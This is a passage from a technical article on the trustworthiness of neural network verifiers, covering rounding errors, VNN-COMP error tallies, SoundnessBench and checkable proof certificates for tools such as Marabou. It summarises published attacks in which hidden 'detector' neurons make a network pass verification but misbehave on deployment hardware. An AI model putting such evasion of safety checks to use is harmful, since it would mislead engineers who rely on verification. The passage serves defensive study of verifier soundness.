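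Such a result involves two nested probabilities. The inner one is the chance that a run is safe, and the outer one is the confidence that the ranges, which come from limited data, are correct. The method also includes a step that validates the model in the environment where the robot will work, because no bound learned from data is guaranteed to hold under different conditions, such as fog when the images were collected on clear days.

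## How far can a verifier's answer be trusted?

Reluplex is sound and complete in theory, but it has reported at least one violation that does not exist. When Yang and colleagues ran it on property 2 of ACAS Xu, it returned an input for network N(1,7) with the scores −0.00, 0.30, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.20. The property fails only if the first score, which is for "clear of conflict", is the highest of the five, but here it is the lowest. Yang and colleagues don't explain the error. Reluplex reported 40 violations of this property, while Marabou, ReluVal and the face-lattice program each reported 39.

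This error was easy to spot because Reluplex printed the input and its scores. If it had instead reported that an unsafe network was safe, there would have been no such output to check.

### Rounding and tolerances

Computers store most real numbers approximately, to about 16 significant digits in double precision and 7 in single precision. Exact methods depend on comparisons, such as whether a value is above 0, and a small rounding error can reverse a comparison when the two sides are nearly equal.

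Linear program solvers introduce their own error because they usually accept a solution that violates a constraint by about a millionth. If the true maximum of a neuron's z is 0.00000001, the solver may return 0. A star-set program would then treat the neuron as always off and omit the piece where it is on.

RPM also has to determine when to treat a number as zero and when to treat two half-spaces as the same. In the double tent on [−1, 1], RPM can cross x = 0 from the left only if it detects that neuron 3 has a degenerate constraint there, with z = 0 throughout. If rounding turned that zero into 10⁻¹⁷·x and the program tested for exactly zero, it would leave neuron 3 off and could stop with half the input set unexplored.

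A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ prevents this but can cause the opposite error. If two neurons switch at x = 0.25 and x = 0.2500001, RPM treats the two faces as one and skips the region between them. This rarely matters, because the network is continuous and its outputs in such a thin region are close to those just outside it. The skipped region can hide a violation only if the property holds by a tiny margin nearby or the network is very steep.

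How much rounding matters therefore depends largely on the margin. Property 1 of ACAS Xu holds by a very wide margin, so rounding is very unlikely to change that verdict. A proof that the tent never exceeds 1 has no margin, because the tent's peak is exactly 1.

### The arithmetic on the robot

The robot's computer rounds too, so even a verifier with perfect arithmetic could give an answer that is wrong for the deployed program.

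In exact arithmetic, a tent system that starts at 2/3 stays there forever. A double-precision program stores 2/3 with an error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and each step doubles the error. After 53 steps the computed state is exactly 1. A proof that this system never enters the unsafe set [0.9, 1] would therefore hold for the mathematical loop but not for the program. Loops that contract distances are much less vulnerable to this problem because they also shrink earlier rounding errors.

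The order of additions can also change the result. Suppose a neuron adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, which should give 1. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so adding from left to right gives 0. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1, and double precision gives 1 in any order.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses this effect to attack verifiers with "detector" neurons, which react to the precision or order of computation and then trigger any behaviour the attacker wants. The network can behave well in the arithmetic that the verifier assumes but badly on the robot. The attacker can insert the detectors into any network using a method by Zombori and colleagues, who in 2021 built networks to fool a complete verifier. This mainly endangers engineers who verify a network that someone else supplied.

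Rounding can also undermine claims about ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took 32 images of handwritten digits and altered each until the complete verifier MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not affect the classification. With so little margin, the deployed network may misclassify an image that MIPVerify verified as safe.

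Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier. It proved the property for 29 of the 32 original images but for none of the altered ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove anything with such a small margin. This looseness protects against rounding errors, though not completely. Jia and Rinard built a network that compares the output of one neuron with 0.0000001. CROWN proves that the neuron is always off and concludes that the classification can't change, but a rounding error larger than that would change it.

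### How wrong answers come to light

The simplest check on a verifier's answer is to run the network on the counterexample it reports, but in 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP found that the same input could give different outputs on different hardware. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once accepting only counterexamples that exactly violated the property and once also accepting those that fell short by up to a millionth. The table shows the wrong answers in the main part of the competition for the seven tools that took part in both years.

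| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The tolerance raised the total number of wrong answers from 62 to 495. For every tool, the number of accepted safety claims fell by exactly as much as the number of wrong answers rose, so all 433 extra errors were claims of safety. Many of these claims may have been correct. For example, suppose tent outputs of 1.0000005 or more are unsafe. The tent never reaches that value, so it is safe, but its output at 0.5 is less than a millionth below it. With a tolerance of a millionth, the input 0.5 therefore counts as a counterexample.

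The organisers changed the test in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. The input must now lie exactly inside the input set, and the output must violate the property when a fixed version of the software runs the network. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

The 2026 figures also include violations reported without a valid counterexample. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955 wrong answers, most of them probably of this kind. On one benchmark, for example, it gave 17 wrong answers, the same as the number of tasks with violations, and no accepted answer on the other 45 tasks. NeuralSAT and nnenum made most of their errors on a single benchmark of text classifiers.

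In 2025, nnenum solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks. In 2026, it again proved the 139 properties that hold, but it found only 44 of the 47 violations and gave a wrong answer on one task. Alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and a new tool, Vibecheck, solved all 186.

Comparing tools exposes a false safety claim only if one of them finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore trains networks to fail on chosen inputs but behave correctly on most others, so that the usual attacks miss the failures. Its 26 networks contain 206 hidden counterexamples, which revealed bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

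In 2026, the competition used a 60-task version of the benchmark, which alpha-beta-CROWN's developers had proposed. Alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 violations and gave one wrong answer, while NeuralSAT found 13 violations and gave eight wrong answers. These results don't show whether the earlier bugs remain. CORA found no violations but gave no wrong answers. CORA and four other tools each proved 14 properties.

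Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns logical formulas into networks. It uses 50 formulas known to have a solution and 50 known to have none, so each tool's answers can be checked. Four tools answered all 100 tasks correctly, while CORA made one error and a tool named SuperSimple made 14.

Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the 2026 competition and scored highest on SoundnessBench. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote most of the software from a person's instructions. Its record is good evidence that its answers are correct, but bugs could still affect tasks outside the competition. A user would have more reason to trust an answer that came with a proof a separate program could check.

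### Proofs that a small program can check

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added such proofs to Marabou. Each proof, or certificate, records the tree of "on" and "off" cases that Marabou ruled out and, for each final case, a short list of multipliers for its linear equations. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear programs, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a case's linear constraints have no solution.

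For the tent on [0, 1], suppose outputs of 1.1 or more are unsafe. The first neuron outputs x. Let z be the second neuron's weighted sum, f its output and y the output of the tent. Then

x − z − 0.5 = 0,

2x − 4f − y = 0.

If the second neuron is off, then z ≤ 0 and f = 0. Adding −2 times the first equation to the second gives

2z + 1 − 4f − y = 0.

With y at least 1.1, the left side is at most −0.1, so it can't equal 0 and this case is impossible. The multipliers −2 and 1 are enough to prove it.

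If the neuron is on, then z ≥ 0 and there is a third equation, f − z = 0. The multipliers −2, 1 and 4 give 1 − 2z − y = 0, whose left side is again at most −0.1.

The checker confirms that the cases cover both states of each split neuron, computes the weighted sums and compares them with zero. It doesn't search, solve linear programs or divide. To keep certificates short, Marabou stores only one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound. Some deductions use the ReLU rule, for example that if f is at most 5, then so is z. Marabou records these deductions separately, and the checker checks them against a fixed list of permitted rules.

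Isac and colleagues tested this on properties 1 to 4 of ACAS Xu. Marabou proved 113 of the 135 properties that hold. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to its running time on average, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the tasks. The checker rejected the multipliers for 77 of the certificates' 1.46 million final cases. The general-purpose solver cvc5, which uses more reliable arithmetic, then proved each of the 77 cases impossible in under 20 seconds. All 113 verdicts were therefore right, although 16 of the original certificates contained flaws.

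The 5.7% figure understates how much producing proofs slows Marabou, because Isac and colleagues switched off the parts of the solver that could not yet produce them. Those parts tighten bounds and normally make the solver faster. The certificates also don't cover the simplification Marabou performs before its search, so checking them can't reveal an error made there.

According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the size of a certificate depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Isac and colleagues note that a method for producing short certificates for every safe network may not exist, because it would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

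The proof checker also needs to be verified. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents an alternative written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. On ACAS Xu certificates, the Imandra checker took about twice as long as the C++ program when it skipped the deductions based on the ReLU rule, and about 150 times as long when it checked everything. If Isac and colleagues' timings apply to the same tasks, a full check would take about fifty times as long as finding the proof. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) gives a formal proof that the core of a newer checker is correct.

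An RPM region list could also serve as a certificate. A checker would confirm each region's activation pattern and map, and that every face is shared with another listed region or lies on the boundary of the input set. It would need exact arithmetic to avoid the tolerance problems described earlier.

### Bounds that allow for rounding

PyRAT's developers claim "floating-point soundness", meaning that rounding inside the tool never makes its bounds too narrow. The usual technique is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three decimal places, for example, a program would store 1/3 as the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. The bounds widen slightly at each operation but always contain the exact result. PyRAT's results are consistent with the claim, since its only two errors in the table appeared when the organisers allowed a tolerance.

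Outward rounding in the verifier doesn't necessarily cover the rounding errors in the robot's computations. An analysis in double precision gives exactly 1 for the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, so its bounds exclude the 0 that a single-precision program may compute. To cover the deployed program, the verifier must also allow for the rounding errors of the robot's hardware and software, in any order of addition they might use.

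### What the running times compare

An engineer can check a reported violation by running the network once on the input the tool found. This check works the same way whichever tool found the input, so the times RPM and ReluVal took to find violations are times to reach the same kind of result. If the engineer runs the input on the robot's own computer, the check also covers the arithmetic used in deployment.

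Times for safety claims are harder to compare because the claims differ in strength. SobolBox gives no proof, alpha-beta-CROWN can run in single or double precision, PyRAT accounts for its own rounding errors, and Marabou can produce a certificate. The competition doesn't require certificates, although its organisers name requiring them as a long-term goal. An engineer who wants more assurance can run a second tool built on a different method, which takes seconds on most ACAS Xu tasks.

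Random samples can partly check a reachable set. Yang and colleagues ran network N(4,7) on 2,000 random inputs, and every output lay inside the set they had computed. Such a test would probably reveal a large missing piece but not a small one. Even a small gap can matter in a control loop, because a step-by-step analysis computes each set from the previous one. Vincent and Schwager's runway analysis used the same list of regions throughout, so a mistake in that list could affect every step.
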